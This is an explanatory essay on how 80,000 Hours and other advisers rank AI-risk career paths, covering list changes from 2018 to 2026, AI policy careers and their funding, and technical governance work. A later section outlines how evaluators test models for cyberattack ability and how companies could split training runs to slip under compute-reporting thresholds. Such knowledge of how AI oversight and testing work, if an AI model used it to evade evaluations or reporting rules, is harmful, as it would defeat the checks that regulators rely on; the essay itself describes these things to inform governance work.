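# How career advisers rank the specialized paths in AI risk work

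## What is being ranked, and how the lists have changed

Career advisers who specialize in AI risk sort the work into families of jobs and rank these by how much good they expect one more person to do in each. The risks are catastrophes for a whole society or for the species. AI systems might pursue goals their developers never intended, a fault researchers call misalignment, and take control away from humans. People might also misuse systems that work as designed. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives as examples of misuse pathogens that extremists or states could build, surveillance strong enough to keep a totalitarian regime in place permanently, and weapons that unsettle nuclear deterrence. A small group might also use AI to seize power. Specialists disagree about which danger should take priority. In a 2026 debate on 80,000 Hours' podcast, Katja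 Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that a takeover by AI is more likely and worse, while Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought held that human power grabs are a comparable risk and deserve far more attention. The disagreement matters for careers because research on misalignment does little to stop a government that misuses an obedient system.

A path is a group of related jobs that career advisers treat as one option. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and company rules that shape how firms build AI and how people use it. Some governance jobs need technical skill, such as designing tests of a model's dangerous abilities or finding ways to verify how a data center uses its chips. 80,000 Hours now treats these jobs as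 a separate path, technical governance. AI security protects models, data and hardware from theft, tampering and misuse. Hardware specialists apply their knowledge of compute (the chips and data-center capacity that train and run AI) mostly to policy work. Other people specialize in China, or go into journalism, advocacy or electoral politics. Others support the field by recruiting and training people (fieldbuilding), choosing which projects to fund (grantmaking), or running organizations. These paths overlap, so someone who tests whether a model could help to make a weapon might count as a safety researcher at one employer and as a governance specialist at another.

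The main publisher of rankings of these paths is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Its lists mix AI paths with others, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It also runs a podcast, a video program, one-on-one advising, a job board and a headhunting service, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). By its own count, more than a million people visit its website each year. Visitors focus most on the top of the list, and the staff wrote the newsletter *Particularly impactful career paths you might have overlooked* partly to draw their attention to other options. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, also advises on this choice on his blog Cold Takes, as does the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *AGI safety career advice* (2023), but neither gives a numbered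 ranking.

### The procedure

In a 2022 Twitter thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and its chief executive at the time, described how the staff make the list. They begin with the global problems they consider most pressing. For each problem, they look for the key bottlenecks, meaning the resources or skills whose shortage most limits progress. They then look for career paths that would relieve a bottleneck and that 30 or more people could follow. Last, they rank those paths by impact, assuming a person would fit each equally well. From 2018 the organization called the top-ranked paths "priority paths"; later versions of the page call them "highest-impact" or "top" career paths.

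In 2022, after funding for the top problems had grown, the staff concluded that the main shortage was now people able to found new projects, rather than money. They added founding to the list. They also moved earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, down to a second tier of paths that they only sometimes recommended, because other people were already giving more money. A path's position therefore depends partly on what everyone else is doing at the time, even when the work itself stays the same.

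Much of the order follows from the first step. A reader who puts climate change or global poverty above AI could follow the same procedure and get a different list, and 80,000 Hours presents its order as conditional on its own view of the problems. Part of its case for AI was how few people were working on the problem. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older problem profile on its site, estimates that there were about 300 worldwide. The emphasis on AI grew in March 2025, when Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organization would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

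The requirement that 30 or more people could follow a path excludes some careers with a great deal of potential. In *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, 80,000 Hours said that being a public intellectual could clearly have a lot of impact, but that it couldn't recommend this path widely. In the same article, the staff said information security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but they had not investigated it much and were unsure. Information security joined the list in 2023. A path can therefore be missing from the list because the staff judged it worse, because too few people could do it, or because they had not yet looked into it closely.

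The ranking deliberately leaves out personal fit, which is how well a given person is likely to do in a path compared with others who might enter it. Todd (2022), in *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?*, traced a career's impact to the problem it addresses, the size of the contribution the path allows, and personal fit. A published list can cover the first two but not fit, because the staff have never met most of their readers. The staff therefore compare two paths by asking where someone who would succeed equally in either would do more good.

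80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018), which introduced the priority paths, also included a version of the procedure for readers to apply to their own case. As 80,000 Hours summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader picks two to four pressing problems, finds the bottlenecks in each, and lists the paths that would relieve them. The reader then focuses on the options with the best personal fit, estimates the impact of the leading ones in numbers, and either narrows the list or starts again. A reader who takes the published order as a personal recommendation skips the step of considering personal fit.

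### What a higher rank implies

When 80,000 Hours ranks one path above another, it is claiming that the higher path has greater expected impact for someone equally suited to both. But in the September 2025 version of its page, it told readers that the best opportunities in a lower path will often be better than most of those in a higher one.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the median job in path A is worth 10 units of good and the median job in path B is worth 5, so A is rightly ranked higher. Suppose also that the value of jobs within each path is log-normally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten (1 in log10). Then about two-thirds of the jobs in A are worth between 1 and 100 units, and about two-thirds of those in B are worth between 0.5 and 50.

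On the logarithmic scale, the median B job trails the median A job by log10(10/5), or 0.30. If one job is drawn independently at random from each path, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The B job comes out ahead when random variation favors it by more than 0.30/1.41 = 0.21 standard deviations, which happens about 42% of the time. The A job therefore comes out ahead only about 58% of the time, even though A's median is double B's.

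Fit can reverse A's advantage over B. If someone's talents would triple the value of any job in B but make no difference in A, the median B job is worth 15 units to them, compared with 10 for A. B then leads on the logarithmic scale by log10(15/10) = 0.18, and a random B job is better than a random A job about 55% of the time. Doubling the value of B jobs would have been enough to make the medians equal. The number of openings has a similar effect because candidates compare offers. Someone with no advantage in fit who has two offers in B and one in A would find the best of the three in B about 58% of the time.

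The same numbers support the remark about the best opportunities in a lower-ranked path. A job at the 90th percentile of B is worth about 96 units, more than about 84% of the jobs in A.

Expected impact is an average, and in a distribution as skewed as this one, the average is far above the impact of a typical job. Path A has a median of 10 units and a mean of about 142, and the best 1% of its jobs supply about half of the total value. An adviser could know both paths' medians exactly and still get the order wrong by misjudging the spread. If B's standard deviation were 1.2 rather than 1, its mean would rise to about 227 units and it should rank above A, though its typical job would still be worth half as much as A's.

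All of this depends on the spread within paths being large compared with the gap between them. If the standard deviation were only 0.3, which is a factor of two, the random B job would win only 24% of the time. If the spread stayed the same but A's median were a hundred times B's, the B job would win about 8% of the time, and ignoring the ranking would be a mistake. Todd (2021), in *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, argued that gaps of this size exist among the careers open to one person. But his comparison includes differences in problem and personal fit as well as path. The entries on a list of priority paths have all passed the same screen for pressing problems and real bottlenecks, so a hundredfold difference between neighbors would be surprising. The actual gaps are hard to know because 80,000 Hours publishes the order of the paths but not the size of the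 differences between them.

Todd wrote in the 2022 thread that the ranking was "sketchy and usually dominated by your fit". Ngo thinks that working on the safety of advanced AI is the best opportunity a person can find to make a difference, but he tells readers to choose among the ways of doing so primarily by personal fit. He describes fit as a mix of what someone is really good at and what they really enjoy. This advice seems right for choosing between two neighboring paths, at least under assumptions close to those of the example. A ranking is more useful to someone who is considering a path far down the list or absent from it, or who had never heard of the top options.

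### Positions from 2018 to 2026

The dates of the main changes are fairly certain. 80,000 Hours published the first list on August 12, 2018. Todd posted his thread on March 25, 2022, according to upcarta's *Benjamin Todd*, a page that collects links to his writing. He described the changes since the previous year but did not give the full ranking. 80,000 Hours added information security in April 2023, in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). Grunewald reviewed the hardware path the same year in *Expert in AI hardware* (2023). By December 2023 the list had 11 entries, including hardware and nuclear weapons, according to Manifold's *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact*, a prediction market where users bet on what the list would contain at the end of 2025.

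| Date | AI governance and policy | Technical safety research | Other paths relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 1st | 2nd | Grantmaking 3rd; work in effective altruist organizations 4th; operations 5th; China specialists 8th |
| March 2022 | Behind technical research | 1st | China-related AI safety and governance replaces China specialists; operations returns; founding new projects joins |
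| April–December 2023 | Behind technical research | 1st | Information security joins in April; AI hardware on the list by December |
| August 2024 | 1st (from 2nd) | 2nd (from 1st) | The same 11 paths as in December 2023 |
| September 2025 | 1st | 2nd | Information security 4th; AI hardware 5th; China-related work 6th; grantmaking 7th; building the effective altruism community 8th; operations 10th |
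| June 2026 | No number; technical governance marked "key bottleneck" | No number, no label | Also marked "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, US electoral politics, scaling organizations |

Technical research and governance have held the first two places in every numbered list in the table, and have swapped places twice. 80,000 Hours explained the August 2024 swap partly by the growing number of governance jobs. The same 11 paths were on the list before that swap, in December 2023, and after it, in September 2025. Lower places changed more between 2018 and 2025. Preventing pandemics rose from 7th to 3rd, grantmaking fell from 3rd to 7th, and global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, fell from 6th to last.

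Some of these comparisons are less solid than they look because the entries themselves changed. China specialists ranked 8th in 2018 and China-related AI work ranked 6th in 2025, but these are different paths. The 2018 entry covered expertise on China in general, which the staff moved to the second tier in 2022 when they created the narrower AI path. Governance kept roughly the same name, but the work changed a good deal. 80,000 Hours recalled in 2024 that when it first recommended the path, there were very few relevant roles and the work was largely research on early ideas. By 2024 the work included export controls, a European statute and international summits. The meaning of an unchanged position can also depend on the length of the list. Tenth place was the bottom in 2018, but in 2025 there was one path below it, followed by a second tier of unranked options.

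80,000 Hours warns that most of these paths are difficult to enter and that people commonly spend years building skills first, which makes changes in the rankings more awkward for readers. A student who chose technical research in March 2022 because it ranked first would have seen it drop to second after 29 months and lose its number by June 2026. The organization suggests that people early in their careers choose a broad set of skills, which may be more useful at that stage than settling on one path.

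Unlike the earlier lists, 80,000 Hours' 2026 page, *Top career paths*, does not number its 24 entries. Six are labeled "key bottleneck": the five AI-related ones in the table and pandemic prevention. The label marks work that 80,000 Hours considers short of people, such as senior management at fast-growing organizations. The other 18 entries include technical research, hardware, China-related work and AI security. Position does not indicate rank in either group, because each is in alphabetical order, with paths not yet reviewed listed separately at the end, also alphabetically.

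Governance no longer has a single position to compare with the earlier ones, because the staff split it into separate entries. Technical governance is labelled a bottleneck, while policy research, AI policy in the US government, congressional staffing and diplomacy are not. Technical research also lacks the label, but this doesn't mean it fell from second place to seventh or below. A bottleneck is a shortage that holds up progress, and a field can be extremely valuable without being the one where people are scarcest. In Todd's account of the procedure, finding the bottlenecks was the second step and ranking the paths was the last. The 2026 page from 80,000 Hours lists the bottlenecks but no longer ranks the paths, and it advises readers to start from a broad list of high-impact options and then choose by personal fit.

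80,000 Hours has since published three of the reviews that its page listed as "coming soon" in June: *Technical governance*, which appeared later that month, *AI policy in the US government*, and *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. The first two carry the same rating, "recommended", even though only technical governance had the bottleneck label in June. Both reviews explain the rating by saying that the career may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. 80,000 Hours describes its research as in-depth for technical governance and medium-depth for government work.

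By November 2026, 80,000 Hours had added AI safety grantmaking to the menu on its site, bringing the number of paths under the AI heading to nine. The paths are not numbered, and the organization does not present the menu as a ranking. Governance is listed first and technical research second, as in the 2025 ranking, but fieldbuilding is now third.

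## AI policy becomes a recommended career, 2017 to 2022

80,000 Hours put AI policy and strategy at the top of its first list in August 2018, when hardly anyone worked in it. The staff were betting that governments and companies would eventually make a few decisions about advanced AI with very long-lasting effects, and that people who had spent years preparing could improve those decisions. Nobody knew what the decisions would be or when they would come, so it was hard to tell newcomers what to study or where to apply.

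### The first guides

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) for 80,000 Hours. He defined AI policy as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, which covers companies' choices as well as laws. He distinguished issues that society already faced, such as liability for driverless cars, from those that much more advanced systems would create or make far more acute. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the second kind. He wanted people to start on these issues early because solutions could take a long time to implement and because some questions are easier to settle before anyone has a stake in the answer.

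Few organizations did this work. Brundage's list of those doing serious research on long-term policy, which he called nearly comprehensive, has only eight entries even after later edits. One of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), did not exist when he first published the guide. He was confident in recommending only certain teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, such as those working on safety, policy and security.

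Brundage thought research was more valuable than advocacy for the time being, since there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years, and suggested that people without clear credentials use that time to gain knowledge and experience. He also advised reading about three AI papers a week until one could talk casually with researchers at a conference. Because the talent pool was small, a newcomer might rise very quickly. But he warned that a careless one could do damage, for instance by persuading officials that machine intelligence would give them an edge over rivals while saying too little about cooperation.

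Carrick Flynn, who ran recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy program, was more pessimistic about how many people the field could use. In a forum post that September, he argued that the field was short of a rare kind of researcher who could do what he called "disentanglement research". *Disentanglement research*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as untangling ideas in an area where the core concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. Flynn's example of someone good at it was the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

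Flynn argued that advising a government on whether to set up a national AI laboratory, or to hold developers strictly liable for accidents, requires a view of what would make the arrival of advanced AI go well. That view depends on vaguer questions, such as whether progress will be steady or sudden and how rival states will react. Until someone breaks these down into questions that ordinary researchers can study, he argued, researchers have little to work on and officials have little to implement. He thought only three or four recommendations were safe to make to governments at that point, among them funding safety research and avoiding arms races. He worried about acting too soon because it is hard to pass a law that reverses one you have just lobbied for.

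This meant that one more person with the rare skill could create work for dozens or hundreds of others, but that most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly. Flynn knew of no good way to identify the skill except a record of using it, so he suggested that people try working on a messy question and see how well they did. He also saw openings for some specialists, for example in Chinese politics and international law, and for operations staff, of whom FHI alone needed four. He advised everyone else to build credentials, seek influential positions, especially in the US government, and be ready to move at short notice once the strategy became clear.

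One reader replied that waiting also had drawbacks. In the meantime, other people would propose policies with less care and gain standing by being early. The reader added that a published proposal attracts critics who improve it long before anyone enacts it. In the reader's view, the advice would be imperfect either way, and the choice was whether it came from people who worried about the long term.

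The objection looks strong in hindsight, and Flynn has since marked the post as one he no longer endorses. 80,000 Hours now tells people considering government work that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Flynn may still have judged the field correctly in 2017. He expected a large increase in implementation work once researchers had made enough progress, and that would produce roughly this kind of shortage of implementers. His advice to wait for a clear strategic picture was weaker, because legislators would not wait for one.

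The path ranked first in 2018 even though jobs were scarce. 80,000 Hours described all ten of its priority paths as extremely competitive but worth testing for anyone who might be a good fit. The ranking assumed equal fit, so a low chance of finding a post did little to lower a path's place. Each person who did get in was also more valuable because they had few colleagues. A reader who looked only at the ranking could easily miss how poor the odds of getting a research job were.

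### The 2019 case for government careers

Government offered far more jobs than the research institutes. In January 2019 Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' specialist on AI policy careers, made the case for these jobs. He drew on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several researchers and outside advisers. The figures below come from the version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) now online, which was revised in July 2023.

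Bowerman expected the US government to play a large part in advanced AI, through regulation or the military, and saw very few people inside it who understood the subject. He thought a capable person could rise far enough to have influence. If AI turned out to be the wrong priority, the same career would still be useful for work on pandemics or preventing war between great powers.

The estimate of how far someone might rise starts from the Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 officials who rank just below the president's political appointees. In what it calls a very simplistic model, 80,000 Hours assumes that only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the service, and estimates that the average one can expect to spend 6% of their career there. The chance of getting in must be higher than 6%, because nobody spends a whole career at that level. For example, if those who were promoted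 spent ten years of a forty-year career in the service, the chance of promotion would be 24%, because a quarter of 24% is 6%.

The 6% is hard to reproduce. The same article gives the number of federal employees in Washington as 370,000, so 7,000 posts would be enough for 1.9% of them, which would make p about 8%. The article's readers might do better than average. 80,000 Hours reported a common belief in Washington that graduates of Yale and Harvard law schools are more likely to reach the top, though it had collected no data on this. It had earlier estimated that graduates of those two schools who tried to enter Congress had a 1 in 12 to 1 in 8 chance of being elected, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers.

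80,000 Hours staff estimated what a senior official might influence by dividing the government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level. That gives $142 million a year per person for the Senior Executive Service and political appointees combined, and $425 million per person for political appointees alone. (These results match the $1.7 trillion budget in a footnote. The $1.2 trillion in the main text would give $100 million and $300 million.) 80,000 Hours warned that the method counts the same money several times and is closer to an upper bound on average influence. It's also a poor guide to AI policy, where an agreement between rival states might matter enormously and cost almost nothing.

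The staff also asked how many people should pursue this path. They wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, since they thought at least that many senior offices would be involved. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, about 200 people should enter. That is enough if all 200 start together and the successful ones reach senior roles around the time of the important decisions. But if the 200 are spread evenly across forty-year careers, and the 10% who succeed hold senior posts for ten years each, only about five are in office at any time (200 × 0.1 × 0.25). Keeping 20 in office would take 800 entrants.

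80,000 Hours said that, to have much impact, a senior official would also have to be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to take the right action. There would have to be a critical juncture, when a choice sets a course that is hard to leave later. Getting rival developers to cooperate would have to be possible, but not so easy that others would achieve it anyway. The staff thought it unlikely that all these conditions would hold, and expected the median person on the path to have little social impact.

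The 80,000 Hours staff put no probabilities on these conditions, but an invented figure can extend the calculation. Suppose that one in five senior posts is in an office that handles the key decision. Then one of the five senior people from the previous example would be in the right place when it comes, and each of the 200 entrants has about a 1 in 200 chance of being that person. Whether these odds are acceptable depends almost entirely on how much a well-prepared official could change the outcome, and the staff had only anecdotes about that. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees they spoke to could describe a large positive effect they had had, sometimes moving billions of dollars to a better use, but the staff could not check these stories.

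The employees said they had more often helped by stopping policies that would have done unintended harm than by starting good ones, so an official can be useful without launching something remarkable. People can also depend less on luck by becoming experts whom officials consult wherever in government a decision ends up, or by building a reputation in a university or think tank and entering as a political appointee. The second route avoids the slow climb through the ranks but is extremely competitive.

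I think the most damaging objection, and one the article underrates, is that concern for the long term may not improve anyone's decisions. 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how much this concern would help someone do better than a typical talented official. Although its article was the main argument for government careers, it also recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, because the companies had more immediate influence over AI and fewer senior people sharing it.

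The 2023 revision was slightly more guarded than the 2019 original. The staff changed "a chance" of having little social impact to "a significant chance", and added "potentially" to their claim that there was room for hundreds of people. They kept their argument about timing. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes "policy windows", short periods in which an issue suddenly becomes ripe for action. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. The staff advise building expertise and connections before a window opens.

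### Who paid for the new posts

Donors financed much of the early growth outside government. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of FHI. According to GovAI, it succeeded an earlier group at Oxford and another at Yale. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021, after Dafoe got the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both positions, according to GovAI. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to the Forum's topic page *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI has since expanded to Washington. A 2026 notice on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* offered $170,000 to $205,000 for someone to lead its US policy work.

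The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, started with far more money than GovAI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a founding grant of $55 million over five years (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019), about fifteen times what the three funders had given GovAI by mid-2022. CSET's head was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies (Muehlhauser, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, 2019). Few people in the effective altruism movement had as much standing with national security officials.

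Open Philanthropy later added $8 million, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records a grant of $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity. In August 2021 CSET announced that its funding had passed $100 million over five years, according to the Forum's page *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the founding grant on Open Philanthropy's behalf, had doubts similar to Flynn's about which policies this expertise should serve. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he wrote that it was very hard to find intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He therefore put much of the money into research and training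 people, hoping they would be ready when an opportunity came. His model was the nuclear security work that foundations had funded before the Soviet Union collapsed, and that Congress used in 1991.

I find this a more convincing reason to fund a field than to join one. A donor can support many people and needs only a few of them to be in the right place, but each of them has only one career.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022 with support from Open Philanthropy, runs the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government. 80,000 Hours recommends the fellowship alongside older programs that lead to government jobs, such as TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

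### Second place in 2022

By March 2022, technical safety research had overtaken governance on the 80,000 Hours list, as research teams looked for more engineers. Governance had also improved as a career path. CSET had roughly doubled its original funding, GovAI had become independent, and some institutes that had once wanted only people who could quickly become leaders in the field had begun to hire junior and mid-career staff. But governance research posts were still scarce, and a government career might take a decade or more to produce results, while an engineer could be useful much sooner. Because the list ranked paths only against each other, governance fell despite these improvements. It was back in first place by August 2024.

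### The criticism from Politico

The network's success in placing people drew criticism. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows might draw Congress toward speculative long-term dangers and away from regulating harm that AI was already doing. They also pointed to the funder's ties to leading AI companies, which could benefit if Congress required licenses that smaller rivals would struggle to get.

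Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organization. Older programs had also used private money to fund congressional fellows.

These replies answer only part of the criticism, because a program can choose neutrally among its applicants and still draw many of them from readers of 80,000 Hours. Since 2019, 80,000 Hours had argued that the future would go better with more people in government who were "concerned about its effects on society over the long-term". But it made that argument in public and told readers that scheming of any sort could be harmful. Publishing a plan to fill government posts with people who share a concern is ordinary politics. People disagree about whether the concern deserves priority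 over present harms, and knowing who pays the fellows doesn't resolve that disagreement.

The adviser, the institutes and the experts they consult share a donor and know each other, so their agreement that AI policy is a top career is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. Open Philanthropy recommended $510,000 for 80,000 Hours in 2018, the year of the first list, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated that grant, had also answered career questions for an appendix to Brundage's guide. Bowerman thanked Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Zwetsloot, among others, for conversations and comments on the 2019 article. In a field this small, it would have been difficult to find experts without such connections, and nothing here suggests that anyone gave advice they didn't believe.

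## Why governance overtook technical research after 2023

When 80,000 Hours moved AI governance back above technical safety research in August 2024, its staff gave nine reasons. Some were changes since 2022: there were many more governance jobs, governments seemed readier to act, AI companies were resisting regulation, and people with strong technical records were choosing to work on policy. Most of the others were arguments for the importance of governance that applied almost as well in 2022, when the same staff ranked it second, but the staff found them more convincing by 2024.

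Effective altruists usually compare options by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much further work would achieve) and neglectedness (how few people already do it). The nine reasons include claims of all three kinds, and some count both for and against governance work. New jobs are a sign that more can be done, but as people fill them the field becomes less neglected. Corporate lobbying makes advocates of safety rules more necessary but less likely to win.

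### What outsiders could check

The claim about jobs should have been the easiest to test, because 80,000 Hours runs a job board, but the staff published no count of openings with the announcement. In 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that technical governance had "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", again without a figure. Job notices do show what the new work involves. In August 2026, the *Opportunities Board* listed a job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, for a specialist to test leading models against realistic cyberattacks, with a salary of $121,785 to $187,093. Another notice was for a policy director to help governments implement AI safety laws and recruit staff to do it.

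Governance work is more tractable when governments are ready to act, and their record since 2024 is mixed. In January 2026 the US House voted 369–22 to stop companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through the cloud, and only 290 House votes are needed to override a presidential veto. But in 80,000 Hours' *How the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, released after the November 2026 elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that tough rules on AI did not have veto-proof support in either chamber. His colleague Luisa Rodriguez reported that, despite the House vote, Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips in data centers abroad.

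CAISI, which Wiblin considers the likely home of any future US regulation, also has a small budget of about $15 million a year. He estimates that Britain spends something like 50 times as much, adjusted for the size of the economy. Muehlhauser, who now leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told 80,000 Hours that the US government spends 25 times more on military marching bands.

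*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a White House executive order and a national security memorandum that direct agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and plan how to supply national security agencies with compute. The order gives no role to the National Security Council, which used to coordinate much of the government's work on emerging technology, though the memorandum has the national security adviser review several documents. An official who had spent years working toward a position on the council to influence such an order could have ended up in the wrong office. 80,000 Hours had described this problem of timing and place in 2019.

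Industry opposition was visible in 2024 and has continued. In 2026, Wiblin accused Anthropic of promoting a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training runs. He campaigns for stricter rules, so this is one side's account. Even if he is right, it's unclear how far industry lobbying should raise the rank of governance as a whole, because company opposition creates work for advocates and organizers, while many governance jobs were in research or testing.

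On neglectedness, the staff said governance was still less developed than technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, gives this some support. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. It found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, and its figure for their graduates, in the mid-hundreds each year, is a guess. On these figures, the technical stream would be roughly four or five times as large. The comparison leaves out people who come to AI policy through law, party politics or the civil service.

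### What depended on judgment

80,000 Hours said it knew of many technically talented people who had moved into governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Outsiders could not count them or tell how many had simply followed the same advisers' advice.

The argument from importance was that governance addresses risks that technical research into misalignment mostly does not, including catastrophic misuse, permanent totalitarian rule and the possible suffering of digital minds. The staff thought it plausible, "though highly uncertain", that such risks account for most potential bad outcomes. The evidence available in 2024 could not settle that, and no later evidence has. Even a large share of the risk would not be enough to show that governance work does more good. Suppose misalignment accounts for 40% of the total risk, technical research affects only that part,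 and governance affects all of it. A technical researcher would still do more good than a governance worker if the percentage by which they reduced misalignment risk were more than 2.5 times the percentage by which the governance worker reduced the total.

The staff also argued that a technical solution to misalignment would need rules to make sure companies used it, and that people working on governance inside the companies could influence those choices. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found in 2026 that its new model Astra was alarmingly good at hacking and paused its biggest training project, then released Astra even though tests could not prove whether it was safe. The case fits both arguments because the company made that decision itself, but it also supports technical work, since better tests might have changed the decision.

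The last of these reasons was that governance might slow AI development and give safety researchers more time. Wiblin now considers slowing down plainly necessary, but he expects it to take another shock at least as great as the 2026 hacks involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Also, neither the United States nor China could yet verify a pause by the other without shutting down data centers. The staff's belief that researchers need more time has therefore grown much faster than the evidence that governance can provide it. Extra time is also useful only if enough people do technical research in the meantime, so the hope of gaining time is a poor reason for a good technical researcher to switch to governance.

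These reasons make a fair case for sending more people into governance than in 2022, but a much weaker one for ranking it strictly above technical research. 80,000 Hours itself said technical research would "easily be many people's best option".

### Two jobs in technical governance

The first reason on the 2024 list was experts' growing interest in technical governance. US export rules show why a policy might need engineers. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months, 80,000 Hours recounts, the chip designer Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials had agreed on the goal, but the rule they wrote didn't achieve it. *Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical research and talent in AI governance, argues more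 generally that governing bodies lack the tools and people to carry out their aims, and that badly designed rules may even backfire.

Testing a model for a dangerous ability is one of the main jobs. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's network might proceed roughly as follows:

1. Describe the threat: who the attacker is, what they already know, and which step they could not manage without the model.
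2. Build test systems that resemble real networks, and set tasks with clear results, such as retrieving a hidden file.
3. Have human specialists attempt the same tasks, so that a score can be compared with a known level of skill.
4. Give the model the tools a determined attacker would have, and work hard to get its best performance. A lazy test can make a dangerous model look harmless.
5. Run each task many times, and decide in advance which results would justify a warning or a delay.
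6. Explain the findings to officials or executives who will never read the logs.

The statistics in the fifth step are easy to misread. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 100 times in a row in about 37% of tests, yet an attacker able to make 1,000 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. With 95% confidence, 100 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 3%. An official who hears that the model "could not do it" will probably conclude more than the test supports.

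Evaluators also depend on access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic then redacted much of the report, according to 80,000 Hours. Evaluators have to negotiate what they may see and publish, because skill at building tests can't make up for a bad agreement.

Other people in technical governance write rules. An agency might want companies to report powerful models before release. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly before it exists, so the drafter chooses a stand-in, such as a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and then looks for ways around it. A company with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. It could then release the model and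 train it for another 60 days as an "update", which adds about 4.1 × 10²⁵. The two runs together exceed the threshold, but neither does alone, so the drafter has to specify that later training counts toward the total.

Better algorithms create another gap. If the company learns to reach the same ability with a third of the compute, the whole project needs only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rule no longer covers it. The drafter might let the agency lower the threshold each year, or add a second trigger based on the results of tests like those described above. The drafter must also decide who must report, how soon, what records they keep, and how an inspector would notice a false figure. Companies and government lawyers will contest each of these choices, so finishing the rule takes the patience to sit through those meetings as well as the ability to do the arithmetic.

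### Why technical governance was marked a bottleneck

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours labeled technical governance a "key bottleneck" but not policy research or government work, and gave no reason. Its later review suggests one. According to 80,000 Hours, people with quantitative backgrounds are badly undersupplied in policy, and a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often enough to be highly valued in Washington. Many of its readers could help fill that shortage quite soon.

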